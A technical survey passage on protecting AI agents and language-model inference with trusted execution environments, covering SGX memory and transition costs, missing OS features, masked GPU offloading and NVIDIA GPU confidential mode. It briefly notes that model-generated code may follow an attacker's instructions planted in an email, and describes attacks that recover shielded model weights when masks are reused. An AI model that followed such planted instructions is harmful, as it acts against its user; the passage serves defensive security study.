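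If a model fits in one socket's memory, the developer can avoid the problem by running two enclaves, one on each socket, each with its own copy of the model. For a 7B model, the second copy takes only another 14 GB, and each enclave should have an overhead close to the roughly 5% measured on one socket. The two copies can serve twice as many users as one, but they don't answer each user any faster. A model too large for one socket's memory has to be split across both sockets and use the link between them.

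The 230% figure may not be permanent, because it results mostly from missing driver support that Intel and the Linux developers could add without new hardware. But the newer measurements are of other platforms. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured TDX virtual machines with protected GPUs, not SGX. Until someone repeats the two-socket test with current software, a developer should assume that the problem remains.

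As a claim about capacity, Premise 3 is therefore true only for early processors, small ones such as the Xeon E, and the very largest models. On a large current Xeon, the difficulty is where the memory is located, and it affects only enclaves that span two sockets. An agent that calls a hosted model fits on one socket. An agent that runs a model of up to about 200 billion parameters also fits if the processor has a 512 GB EPC and the server has that much memory installed on that socket, though a model that size may run too slowly on a CPU to be useful.

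## What it costs to enter and leave an enclave, and why tool use makes it awkward

An agent that fits into protected memory still has to leave the enclave whenever it needs a file or a network connection. Premise 4 is that these transitions are slow. Forough and colleagues don't report how long they take, but researchers have measured this since 2017, and a transition takes a few millionths of a second. These delays slow down a database server that makes hundreds of thousands of transitions a second, but an agent makes far fewer.

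### Calls in, calls out and interrupts

Suppose the mail agent asks its payment broker to pay the plumber €180. With Intel's development kit, the request enters the enclave in these steps, which Weisse, Bertacco and Austin (2017), in *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*, describe:

1. Library code outside the enclave looks up the right enclave, takes a lock, finds a free thread slot and saves some of the processor's registers.
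2. The processor's entry instruction switches off debugging and tracing, checks the enclave's control records, stores the outside program's remaining registers and loads the enclave's own.
3. Code inside the enclave checks that the request lies entirely outside protected memory, then copies it in. Without the copy, the host could change €180 to €1,800 after the broker had approved the amount.
4. The broker does its work and copies the result out, and the exit instruction reverses the switch.

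The enclave makes a call out to send the payment over the network. It copies the encrypted message to ordinary memory, exits, and re-enters with the result. Leaving flushes the address translations that the processor stored for the enclave. According to *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX*, the processor must then load them again and check each one against its record of which enclave owns each page.

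When an interrupt forces an exit, there are no arguments to copy, and a resume instruction later restores the registers that the processor saved inside the enclave. But if the exit was caused by an error that the enclave's own code has to handle, the host must enter the enclave an extra time to run the handler. *HyperEnclave* (2022), which describes a rival TEE, reports that handling such an error entirely inside that TEE's protected environment was about 110 times as fast as SGX's procedure. The difference matters most for software that uses these errors in normal operation, such as Java's runtime.

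### Measured costs

Weisse and colleagues timed empty calls into and out of an enclave on a desktop Core i7, running each kind 200,000 times. The calls took from about 8,200 processor cycles, when the data needed for the switch were already in the processor's cache, to about 17,000, when the cache was empty. An ordinary system call takes about 150. Passing 2 KB of data added roughly 900 to 3,100 cycles, partly because Intel's software development kit cleared buffers one byte at a time.

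Security fixes then made entering and leaving an enclave slower. *sgx-perf* (Weichbrodt, Aublin and Kapitza, 2018) timed the entry and exit instructions without the library code around them. A round trip took 5,850 cycles before the fixes, 10,170 after those for Spectre, and 13,100 after a further fix for Foreshadow. Both flaws can expose an enclave's data. *Speeding up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications* (Svenningsson, Paladi and Vahidi, 2021) found a similar rise for complete calls into an enclave, which successive updates had made 111% slower with a full cache and 58% slower with an empty one.

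For server hardware, *The Road to Trust* (2024) gives averages from a 3rd-generation Xeon, without stating which security updates it had.

| Measurement | Processor | Cycles per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Weisse and colleagues, call in | Desktop Core i7 | 8,640 (full cache), 14,170 (empty) |
| Weisse and colleagues, call out | Desktop Core i7 | 8,314 (full cache), 14,160 (empty) |
| Weichbrodt and colleagues, instructions only | Early SGX processor | 5,850, later 10,170, then 13,100 |
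| *The Road to Trust*, call in | 3rd-generation Xeon | 10,988 |
| *The Road to Trust*, call out | 3rd-generation Xeon | 9,337 |

Comparable cycle counts for later Xeons are scarce. *Fides* (2025) describes a system that lets many servers agree on shared data, and its measurements provide a partial check. An empty call into the enclave took 10.46 microseconds with SGX protection and 7.62 in the development kit's simulation mode, which runs the same software without protection. The hardware therefore added 2.84 microseconds, or about 8,500 cycles at 3 GHz. About 10,000 cycles, or 3.3 microseconds, seems a fair estimate for a current server, although some calls may take almost twice as long.

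### Calls without switching

Weisse and colleagues give the example of a database that answers 200,000 requests a second and makes at least one system call for each. At 8,200 cycles per call, switching out of the enclave and back takes up 41% of a 4 GHz core. In their tests of a database, a web server and an encrypted network tunnel, SGX reduced performance by as much as 79%.

HotCalls avoids the switch by using a helper thread outside the enclave that constantly checks a small area of ordinary memory. To send a network packet, the enclave takes a lock on that area, writes down which call it needs and where the data are, and sets a "go" flag. The helper makes the system call and sets a "done" flag. The enclave waits for that flag, so the processor never leaves the enclave. Most such calls took less than 620 cycles, and almost all took less than 1,400. The three programs handled 2.6 to 3.7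 times as much work as with ordinary SGX calls.

A helper that constantly checks for requests takes up a whole logical core, a quarter of a rented machine with four. It can sleep when no requests arrive, but waking it requires an ordinary call. If it is busy with another request, the enclave has to wait or make an ordinary call. The helper also cannot prevent exits caused by interrupts.

*SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless* (2023) explains that Intel's kit offers switchless calls alongside ordinary ones, and Gramine has a similar option. Svenningsson and colleagues found that switchless calls in their own library were about 20 times as fast as ordinary calls, and security updates barely affected them. The library can also combine several calls into one request. Weichbrodt and colleagues recommend combining calls too, since a call is usually wasteful if its work takes less time than the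 switch. They point out that even a lock between two threads can require two calls out of the enclave, one to put the waiting thread to sleep and one to wake it.

### Three counts for an agent

An agent spends most of its time waiting for a language model. If the model produces 20 tokens a second, each token takes 50 milliseconds. The table compares that with the time spent on transitions, at 3.3 microseconds each.

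| Task | Round trips | Time spent on transitions | Compared with one 50 ms token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential request | 1 | 3.3 microseconds | 0.007% |
| One agent turn with 300 system calls | 300 | 1 millisecond | 2% |
| One token, with every linear step of a 32-layer model sent out | 224 | 0.75 milliseconds | 1.5% |

The credential request takes one call into the enclave. The broker also needs to call out of the enclave to reach the payment service, but 20 of those calls would bring the total to only about 70 microseconds. The slower connection set-up in DelegaTEE, the SGX password broker, added about 700 times as much delay.

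The figure of 300 system calls applies if the whole agent runs in an enclave. By comparison, Gramine's *Performance tuning and analysis* reports about 200 exits and entries for a program that only prints a greeting. If the model writes 100 tokens in the turn, the turn takes at least five seconds, and the transitions for 300 calls take up 0.02% of it. Even 10,000 system calls would add 33 milliseconds, less than the model takes to write one token. If a provider ran 1,000 agents on one server, each making 300 calls every five seconds, the transitions would use about a fifth of one core.

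The last count applies to masked offloading, in which an enclave disguises data and sends them to an untrusted GPU. Each layer of a Llama model multiplies by seven weight matrices. Three produce the queries, keys and values for attention, one processes the attention result, and three belong to the feed-forward part that follows. With one call out of the enclave per multiplication, a model with 32 layers needs 224 calls per token. This count covers only the switches, not the time needed to disguise the vectors, copy them or compute on them. If masked offloading is slow, transitions are probably not the main reason.

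A model that runs entirely inside the enclave makes few calls to code outside it, which is consistent with the low overhead that Chrapek and colleagues measured for SGX on one socket.

Omega, the agent runtime built on an AMD confidential virtual machine, uses AMD's privilege levels to separate agents from more trusted software, and switching between these levels also takes time. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured 24,465 cycles for a round trip, more than twice the number assumed for an SGX transition. In a set of web tasks, agents called Omega's services three times at the start and twice in each turn. From these counts, they estimated that the switches would take 0.005% to 0.03% of an agent's end-to-end time. They had to estimate this because their prototype did not yet include the privilege levels.

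Omega's figure is low partly because an operating system inside the virtual machine handles the agent's ordinary system calls. A whole agent in SGX has to leave the enclave for many of those calls. With 300 calls per turn, it would use 30 to 60 times as many cycles on switches as Omega, depending on how one counts Omega's. The switches would still take less than 2% of the total time.

Premise 4 is therefore true for busy network servers as a claim about speed, but weak for agents. Forough and colleagues are right that whole agents are cumbersome to run in SGX, but a better reason than speed is that some of the things agents do work poorly or not at all inside an enclave.

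### What agents ask of an operating system

Forough and colleagues list web search, code execution, database queries, calls to outside services and file access as typical tools. Some of these need only a network connection, but an agent that runs a program it has written has to start a new process, and one that uses a web browser starts many.

On ordinary Linux, starting a process adds little overhead because the standard call, fork, creates a copy of the running program that shares the original's memory pages until one of them changes something. SGX enclaves cannot share protected pages this way because each page belongs to exactly one enclave. According to Gramine's feature list, each child process gets a new enclave. The parent must then send its state to the child in encrypted form, which Kariuki and colleagues describe as a significant overhead.

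Creating the enclave takes time too. Intel says the processor measures an enclave 256 bytes at a time, so each 4 KB page takes 16 steps. An enclave with 100 MB of measured code and data needs about 390,000 steps. An agent that runs ten short shell commands would go through this ten times, and each child would also take up protected memory.

Gramine's feature list, which mostly describes version 1.6 from November 2023, shows several gaps that matter for agents. Many of the Linux system calls that Gramine leaves out are obsolete or rare.

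| What the agent does | What it needs from Linux | What Gramine provides in SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command or script | A new process | A new enclave for each process |
| Confines code it has just written | System-call filters (seccomp) and separate namespaces | Neither |
| Drives a browser | Both of the above, and memory shared between processes | Shared memory only where the host can read it |
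| Holds many connections open | epoll or io_uring, efficient ways to wait for many events | epoll through a slower substitute; no io_uring |
| Watches a folder for new files | inotify, which reports changes | Nothing |
| Compiles code while running | Changing whether memory is writable or executable | Works only where SGX can change enclave memory after start-up |

Starting a process, as in the first row, can also corrupt Gramine's internal records if another thread is changing them at the same time, and the program may then fail. Agent software often runs several threads, for example to keep a conversation going while a tool works. A developer can forbid child processes. According to Gramine's documentation, many programs, including Python, have a fallback for this, but it does not help when the tool is itself a separate program.

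The lack of confinement is more serious, because code written by a language model may be wrong or may follow an attacker's instructions in an email. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which over 75% of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without isolation. On Linux, developers usually confine such code with the filters and namespaces in the second row. If generated code runs in the agent's own enclave, it can reach the agent's secrets. If it runs in a new enclave, it has no direct access to those secrets, but the developer still cannot use the usual Linux tools to limit what it does. In both cases, the measurement that a remote user checked cannot include the code, because the code did not exist yet.

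Browsers depend on the same features. Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome, divides its work among many processes, confines them with filters and namespaces, and passes data between them through shared memory, so it is unlikely to run in Gramine without extensive changes. Even if it did, the operator could read any web page contents in shared memory that the host can read.

Network connections are a smaller obstacle. Each ordinary request to send or receive data becomes one call out of the enclave, and Gramine's developers write that the substitute for epoll has never been a real bottleneck. On processors before Intel's Ice Lake generation (the 3rd-generation Xeons), an enclave cannot read the processor's clock counter, so a program has to exit to get the time. Newer processors let the enclave read the counter directly, so it no longer has to exit.

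The first version of SGX fixed an enclave's memory when the enclave started, so the developer had to guess how much the agent would need. The second version lets a running enclave add pages and change their permissions with the operating system's help, although each change can force an exit. On hardware without this feature, Gramine makes all enclave memory readable, writable and executable, and silently ignores requests to change these permissions. An attacker who can write data into such an enclave may be able to run that data as code.

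Occlum avoids creating a new enclave for each program by running several programs in one. But two copies of a program cannot occupy the same addresses, so Occlum cannot support an ordinary fork, and developers may have to change programs that rely on fork. Since Occlum no longer separates these programs from one another, a faulty tool can also access the agent's memory. Chrapek and colleagues chose Gramine partly because it has fewer requirements for program format. But they found that a system call can be very slow if Gramine only partly implements it.

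How much this matters depends on the agent. The mail agent searches old messages, makes calendar entries and pays bills, and a single Python process can do all three over network connections. If the plumber sends the invoice as a PDF, a Python library can read it without starting another program. This agent could run in Gramine with some effort. A coding agent, or one that books the plumber's visit through a website, would be hard to run there. Its developer would have to leave the generated programs or the browser outside the enclave, where the operator can read and alter everything they handle.

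TEEVISOR, a system by Kariuki and colleagues, runs SGX programs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine and adds a second mode with features that Intel's hardware lacks. In this mode, an enclave can handle its own errors, keep its library operating system separate from the application, and create copies that share memory pages. Copying takes 93 microseconds per megabyte, so a 2 GB agent would still need about 0.2 seconds for each new process. Entering an enclave takes 9.7 microseconds, roughly three times the figure assumed here for Intel's hardware. The added features are worth the slower transitions for an agent that starts programs often and spends most of its time waiting for a model.

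## Using an untrusted GPU from inside an enclave

Premise 5, that GPUs lie outside the enclave, matters because language models run much faster on a GPU. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, took about 14 times as long in a protected virtual machine without a GPU as on an unprotected GPU. The gap can be far wider for a single large matrix multiplication, which *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) measured as 1,000 to 5,000 times slower in an SGX enclave on two 4th-generation Xeons than on an NVIDIA H100. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an enclave use an untrusted GPU.

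### Why SGX stops at the processor

A GPU normally fetches its input by reading the computer's memory directly, but SGX blocks such reads of enclave memory. The enclave therefore has to copy the data to ordinary memory, where the operator can read it.

An enclave also lacks access to the GPU's driver (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018, *Slalom*), the software that sends the GPU commands and manages its memory. The driver runs in the untrusted operating system, so the host has to pass on every request. The host can also inspect the GPU's memory or change the program the GPU runs.

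Ordinary encryption does not solve this because the GPU would have to decrypt the data before computing on it, and an ordinary GPU cannot store a key out of the operator's reach. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Tramèr and Boneh rejected it because the enclave could do the same calculation faster by itself.

### Masked offloading

Slalom relies on a simple property of matrix multiplication. If *W* is a matrix of model weights, *x* is the private input and *r* is a random vector, then

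*W*(*x* + *r*) = *Wx* + *Wr*

The enclave can use this to disguise its input and remove the disguise afterwards:

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave draws a random mask *r* and calculates the correction *Wr*.
2. When the input arrives, the enclave sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *r*).
4. The enclave subtracts *Wr*, which leaves *Wx*.

The enclave then computes the layer's nonlinear step itself and repeats the process with a new mask for the next layer. In VGG16, an image-recognition model, the nonlinear steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread.

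Slalom does all its masked arithmetic modulo a prime number, so values that reach the prime start again from zero. For example, let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), let *x* be (3, 1), and let the prime be 13. The correct result is *Wx* = (7, 6).

| Value | Who calculates it | Before reduction | Modulo 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask *r* | Enclave, in advance | (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| Correction *Wr* | Enclave, in advance | (29, 27) | (3, 1) |
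| Masked input *x* + *r* | Enclave | (15, 6) | (2, 6) |
| *W*(*x* + *r*) | GPU | (10, 20) | (10, 7) |
| Result minus correction | Enclave | (7, 6) | (7, 6) |

The GPU receives only (2, 6). If the input had been (5, 9), the mask (10, 10) would have produced the same pair. Every possible input has exactly one mask that produces (2, 6), and the enclave chooses all masks with equal probability, so the pair reveals nothing about the input. This is called a one-time pad, and it is secure only if the enclave never reuses a mask.

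Model weights and inputs are not whole numbers, so Slalom multiplies them by 2⁸ and rounds the results. It then does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. The rounding reduced the accuracy of the image models in Tramèr and Boneh's tests by less than 0.5%.

### Checking the GPU's answers

The operator can still make the GPU return a wrong result, which in the mail agent might change a tool call. The enclave could check the result by repeating the multiplication, but then the GPU would save no work. Slalom uses a quicker test that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random vector *s* and calculates *t* = *sW* in advance. If *y* is the correct result, then *s*·*y* = *t*·*x*.

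In the example, suppose *s* is (4, 9), which makes *t* equal to (17, 31), or (4, 5) modulo 13. For the correct result (7, 6), *s*·*y* is 82 and *t*·*x* is 17, and both equal 4 modulo 13. If the GPU's error had changed the result to (8, 6), *s*·*y* would be 86, or 8 modulo 13, and the enclave would reject it.

Here, a wrong result passes the test with a probability of at most 1 in 13, because each entry of *s* can take 13 values. Slalom chooses each entry from about a million values and runs the test twice, which lowers the probability to about one in a trillion per layer. The largest matrices in the layers of Llama 3 8B are 4,096 by 14,336. Multiplying a vector by one of them takes 58.7 million multiplications, while testing the result once takes 18,432.

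With both masks and checks, Slalom processed roughly 4 to 11 times as many images per second as the enclave could alone. Tramèr and Boneh used a desktop Core i7 and an NVIDIA TITAN XP. The enclave ran on a single thread, and VGG16 was several times the size of its protected memory. Offloading helped even more when they repeated the tests on an ordinary processor without SGX, so these limits do not explain the gain.

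### The cost of the corrections

The enclave needs exactly as many multiplications to calculate *Wr* as to calculate *Wx*. Bruhns and colleagues point out that Slalom's preparation and its later work together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave. Slalom's published code avoided this extra time by calculating the corrections outside the enclave, which a comment in the code describes as "obviously insecure".

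Masked offloading can still shorten the wait for an answer if the enclave has idle time. The mail agent could prepare corrections overnight and use them when mail arrives in the morning. But the seven multiplications in each layer of Llama 3 8B produce 43,008 numbers per token, and each number needs a correction. Over 32 layers, at four bytes per number, the corrections take up 5.5 MB per token. A 10,000-token prompt would use up 55 GB of corrections, which the enclave would then have to discard. Slalom can store them encrypted outside the enclave, but the enclave then has to load and decrypt them in time for each layer.

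Bruhns and colleagues propose a method for preparing masks called Carnival. The GPU generates 453 random vectors and multiplies each by *W*. The enclave secretly picks a random subset, adds up its vectors to get a mask, and adds up the matching products to get the correction, so the only arithmetic it does is addition. From their speed measurements, they estimate that preparation would be 2.2 to 11 times as fast as in Slalom.

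### Why transformers are harder

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between linear and nonlinear steps in every layer. The enclave can't remove a mask after a nonlinear step, because *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) generally differs from *f*(*x*), so the data have to return to the enclave several times per layer. The transitions take little time, but the GPU has to wait while the enclave unmasks the data, does the nonlinear step and masks the result.

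Attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones, causes a different problem. It multiplies two matrices that both come from the prompt. If *Q* and *K* are the private matrices and *R* and *S* are their masks, then

(*Q* + *R*)(*K* + *S*)ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ + *QS*ᵀ + *RK*ᵀ + *RS*ᵀ

The enclave can compute only the last term in advance. The two middle terms depend on the prompt, so the enclave would have to compute them after the prompt arrives, which would take more work than computing *QK*ᵀ directly. TwinShield uses a combination of scaling and shuffling to send attention to the GPU, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues say this method is open to algebraic attacks and has no security proof.

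If attention stays in the enclave, the enclave's share of the work grows with the length of the prompt. For the last token of a 10,000-token prompt, attention in Llama 3 8B takes about 82 million multiplications per layer, compared with 218 million for the seven weight matrices, so more than a quarter of the multiplications would remain in the enclave.

Preparing corrections only when they are needed is very slow. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this for Llama 3 8B with an SGX server and an NVIDIA A100. Their system masked only one multiplication per layer. The first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with masks built from a small stored set. Their enclave code used a single thread, so a better program would reduce the difference, but calculating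 *Wr* on demand would still make the enclave do the kind of multiplication meant for the GPU.

### Keeping the private part of a model small

Many of the systems that followed Slalom protect the model's weights instead of the user's input. In their setting, a company installs its model on a customer's machine and wants to stop the customer from copying it. Slalom does not help with this, because it gives the weights to the untrusted GPU.

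A common approach was to train the model first and then put its most sensitive layers in the TEE. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such systems published from 2018 to 2023, sorted them into five types and attacked one of each. The attacker also had public models, which companies often build their own from. Its copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made without access to any weights. With all the weights exposed, the figure was 4.57, so some of these systems gave almost no protection.

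Li and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps. Training on private data changes weights throughout the model, so no small group of layers contains everything private. TEESlice therefore divides the model before training:

1. The developer takes a public model as the backbone, which will run on the GPU.
2. The developer adds small extra parts, called slices, and trains only these on the private data.
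3. A pruning procedure shrinks the slices for as long as the loss of accuracy stays below a set limit.
4. The finished slices run in the TEE.

The attacker already has the backbone, so they learn nothing new by seeing it on the GPU. Li and colleagues report the same protection as running the whole model in the TEE, with about a tenth of the computation. They extended the method to large language models with LoRA, a technique that adapts a model by training small additional matrices.

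This is a good example of premise 2, since the developer designs the private part to be small and separable. TEESlice would suit a company that trains an agent's model on its own correspondence. It protects what the model learned in training, but its threat model does not cover the text a user later gives the model. The mail agent has the opposite need, because it can use a public model but the plumber's invoice and the rest of the user's mail are private.

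### Masks from a small fixed set

Since fresh corrections take so much time and memory, some systems store a small set of secret vectors together with their products. To make a new mask, the enclave multiplies each stored vector by a random number and adds the results. It gets the correction by combining the stored products in the same way. For the multiplication that Saini and colleagues studied in Llama 3 8B, a set of ten vectors reduced the memory needed per layer from 224 MB to 0.7 MB and the time from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds.

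Each mask is a different combination of the same ten vectors. A mask has 14,336 entries but can vary in only ten independent directions, so the data have no protection in the other 14,326.

The same thing happens with two numbers. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (1, 2) and the private input is (3, 1). Masking with *c* times (1, 2) gives (3 + *c*, 1 + 2*c*). Twice the first number minus the second is 5 for any *c*, just as it is for the unmasked input. The mask hides each number separately but exposes this combination. The enclave is in effect reusing the same secret key, which a one-time pad does not allow.

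Saini and colleagues used this flaw against a simulated system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which protects a model's weights by shuffling them in a secret order. The simulation hid that order only with masks from a fixed set. Their single-threaded program recovered one layer's secrets in about 6.2 minutes for Llama 3 8B and about 101 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The recovered model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the TEE.

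Enlarging the set only made the attack take proportionally longer. Using a random selection from the set for each mask did not prevent it either.

The flaw also defeats the integrity checks of Soter and TSQP. These systems mix test inputs, whose correct outputs the TEE already has, with the real data they send to the GPU. They build the tests from ten fixed vectors, so an observer can learn to recognize them. A dishonest operator could then return correct results for the tests and alter the others. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulation of Soter and state that TSQP uses the same mechanism. They did not recover either system's weights.

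The flaw does not affect models that run entirely in an enclave, or Slalom, because it uses each mask only once. Slalom's integrity check does reuse the secret vector *s*, but this is safe because *s* never leaves the enclave. TEESlice's division of the weights does not depend on masks, although Saini and colleagues include it among the systems that might need to reuse masks to handle large models efficiently.

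Carnival seems to have a similar problem with language models. Its masks are sums of 453 vectors that the GPU generated, while a vector in Llama 3 8B has at least 4,096 entries. The masks therefore leave most directions uncovered, and the operator knows which ones. Bruhns and colleagues' security argument concerns sums of single numbers, so it does not rule out this problem for long vectors.

If a system reused the masks that hide its prompts, it would expose most of each hidden state, and an operator could try to recover the text from that. Saini and colleagues suggest having a trusted server send the TEE single-use masks and corrections. For the mail agent, the server would have to send about 55 GB for every 10,000-token prompt. A trusted server that can calculate those corrections could also run the model.

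Other fast ways of disguising weights have problems too. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness common to existing lightweight schemes for language models. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports a slowdown of 1.49 times, compared with 112 times for running the model in the TEE. But LoRO also builds the masks for all its layers from a few reused factors, so it needs testing against attacks of this kind.

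### SpliTEE's single-use noise

SpliTEE, published in September 2026, applies masked offloading to the user's prompt and uses each mask only once. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine instead of an SGX enclave, but the algebra is the same. The virtual machine computes attention, the nonlinear steps and one of the seven multiplications in each layer, and sends the other six to the GPU.

The masks are ordinary random noise, with no arithmetic modulo a prime. This avoids rounding the model's numbers to integers, but it gives up the perfect secrecy of a one-time pad because the masked values do not wrap around, so a very large one suggests a large input. The noise has standard deviation Δ/ε, where ε is the privacy budget, as in CMIF, and Δ is an upper limit on how far the vector can move when one token changes.

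Too much noise damages the answer. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so adding a large number to a small one and subtracting it again can lose part of the small one. The table compares 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B with those of the unprotected model. Each prompt had *n* tokens, where *n* was between 100 and 250.

| Masking | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity in meaning |
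|---|---|---|---|
| SpliTEE, ε = 1/√*n* (most noise) | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slalom's method | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% |

Slalom's result comes from the 8-bit rounding it used for image models, and more careful rounding might do better. TwinShield, which also rounds to integers, lost at most 1.9% in accuracy.

On average, SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as the unprotected GPU, compared with 14 times for the virtual machine alone. With a second model, Qwen3 4B, generating 800 tokens took up to 36 seconds instead of almost 83. SpliTEE prepares its corrections in advance, as Slalom does, so these times do not include all the work.

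To test privacy, Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data the GPU receives. Without masks, the reconstructions were about 80% similar in meaning to the originals. At ε = 1, the similarity was about 5%, and the reconstructions shared fewer words with the originals than unrelated prompts shared with one another. The attack failed at ε = 1,000 but succeeded at ε = 2,500.

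The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. For one multiplication on a prompt of *n* tokens, the privacy parameter is √*n* × ε, or 10 for 100 tokens at ε = 1. A value of 10 allows an observer to tell two prompts apart as easily as two bell curves whose centres are ten standard deviations apart, which hardly overlap. If all six multiplications in all 28 layers use separate noise, the value rises to about 130 before the model has written any tokens. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would have to include every use of the GPU, but they leave this out because it would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

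This is a worst-case limit, and the real leak may be far smaller. But the attack used data from only one layer and had to reconstruct the text without a starting guess. The tests did not cover the easier task of an operator who suspects that an email contains a particular standard invoice and only needs to check whether the masked data fit that guess.

SpliTEE also assumes that the operator watches the GPU but does not interfere with it, so SpliTEE does not check the GPU's results. The mail agent's operator can interfere, and could alter a tool call by changing those results. Adding Freivalds' test would not be straightforward, because the test is designed for exact arithmetic and SpliTEE's results contain small rounding errors.

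### When masking is still worth using

An enclave can therefore use an untrusted GPU safely, but only if it prepares a fresh correction for every multiplication. This makes sense for an agent with short prompts and long idle periods, on a server whose GPU has no protection. One reason to consider it is that protected GPUs cost more. Li and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090, which has no trusted environment.

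The mail agent has the idle periods, but its prompts can run to 10,000 tokens. SpliTEE's speed tests used prompts of about 100 tokens, and both the store of corrections and the attention work would be much larger at 10,000. If the agent's model is small, the developer would do better to run it entirely on the processor, where Chrapek and colleagues found that SGX added only about 5% overhead on one socket. This needs no masks and keeps the prompt and the reply inside the enclave. If the processor is too slow for the model, the agent needs a GPU with its own data protection.

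## What a GPU trusted environment adds

NVIDIA has built this kind of protection into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper-generation H100. In confidential mode, the GPU keeps the model's weights, the prompt and the KV cache in its own memory, where the host cannot read them, and computes on them without masks or corrections. Existing programs mostly run unchanged. For an agent that runs its own model, this removes the biggest obstacle to protecting the whole agent. Premise 5, that GPUs lie outside the enclave, still holds because the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU side, and an SGX enclave cannot replace that virtual machine.

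### From power-on to the first prompt

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how confidential mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details from patents, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. If the mail agent runs in a confidential virtual machine with one H100, the GPU goes through these steps before it receives any mail:

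1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key, the device identity key, into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The host's software cannot read the private key.
2. When the GPU starts, small security processors on the chip check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU combines measurements of the firmware with its built-in secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses the device identity key to certify it.
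3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory and control registers.
4. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a standard protocol for authenticating devices called SPDM. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
5. The GPU sends a report with 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key. The virtual machine checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
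6. If everything matches, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready and the driver starts accepting work.

According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can also set the ready flag by hand. A remote party should therefore ask for the GPU's report and not assume that the virtual machine checked it.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The operator can reach it too, so when the driver sends the plumber's invoice to the model, it encrypts the tokens and adds an authentication code before putting them in the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks the code and decrypts the tokens into its protected memory. The reply returns the same way. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the check fails if the operator puts an old message back.

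Gu and colleagues tested how much the host can still see. They read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. Only 0.02% returned a value other than zero or an error in confidential mode, compared with 7.94% in normal mode. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 positions are for. The team also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands in the bounce buffer but leaves the headers readable. An operator can use the headers to follow the commands' progress, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some commands. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.

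None of these leaks exposed a prompt. But Gu and colleagues could not inspect the software that moves prompts and weights to the GPU, because NVIDIA keeps it closed.

### What Hopper leaves exposed and what later GPUs change

According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt its memory. The firewall stops the host from reading the unencrypted data. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to probe them. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues point out that the attacks could easily destroy the chip.

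The links between GPUs are easier to reach. A 70B model's 140 GB of weights exceed the 80 GB of memory on the common H100, so the developer has to split the model across several GPUs. The GPUs exchange hidden states over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which Hopper does not encrypt. Someone who taps the link could try to recover the mail from those hidden states. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper also requires one virtual machine to take all eight GPUs in the server.

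Secondary sources disagree about which NVIDIA GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, from the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both its memory and NVLink, although no cloud provider offered one in confidential mode for them to test. Mishra (2026), in *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*, shows "sealed" memory even on Hopper. NVIDIA's own documents are less definite about memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms NVLink encryption for the B200 and B300. Nertney and Mandakolathur also mention in passing keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But that remark covers Hopper as well as Blackwell and conflicts with Chrapek and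 colleagues' account of the H100, so it does not settle whether Blackwell encrypts its memory.

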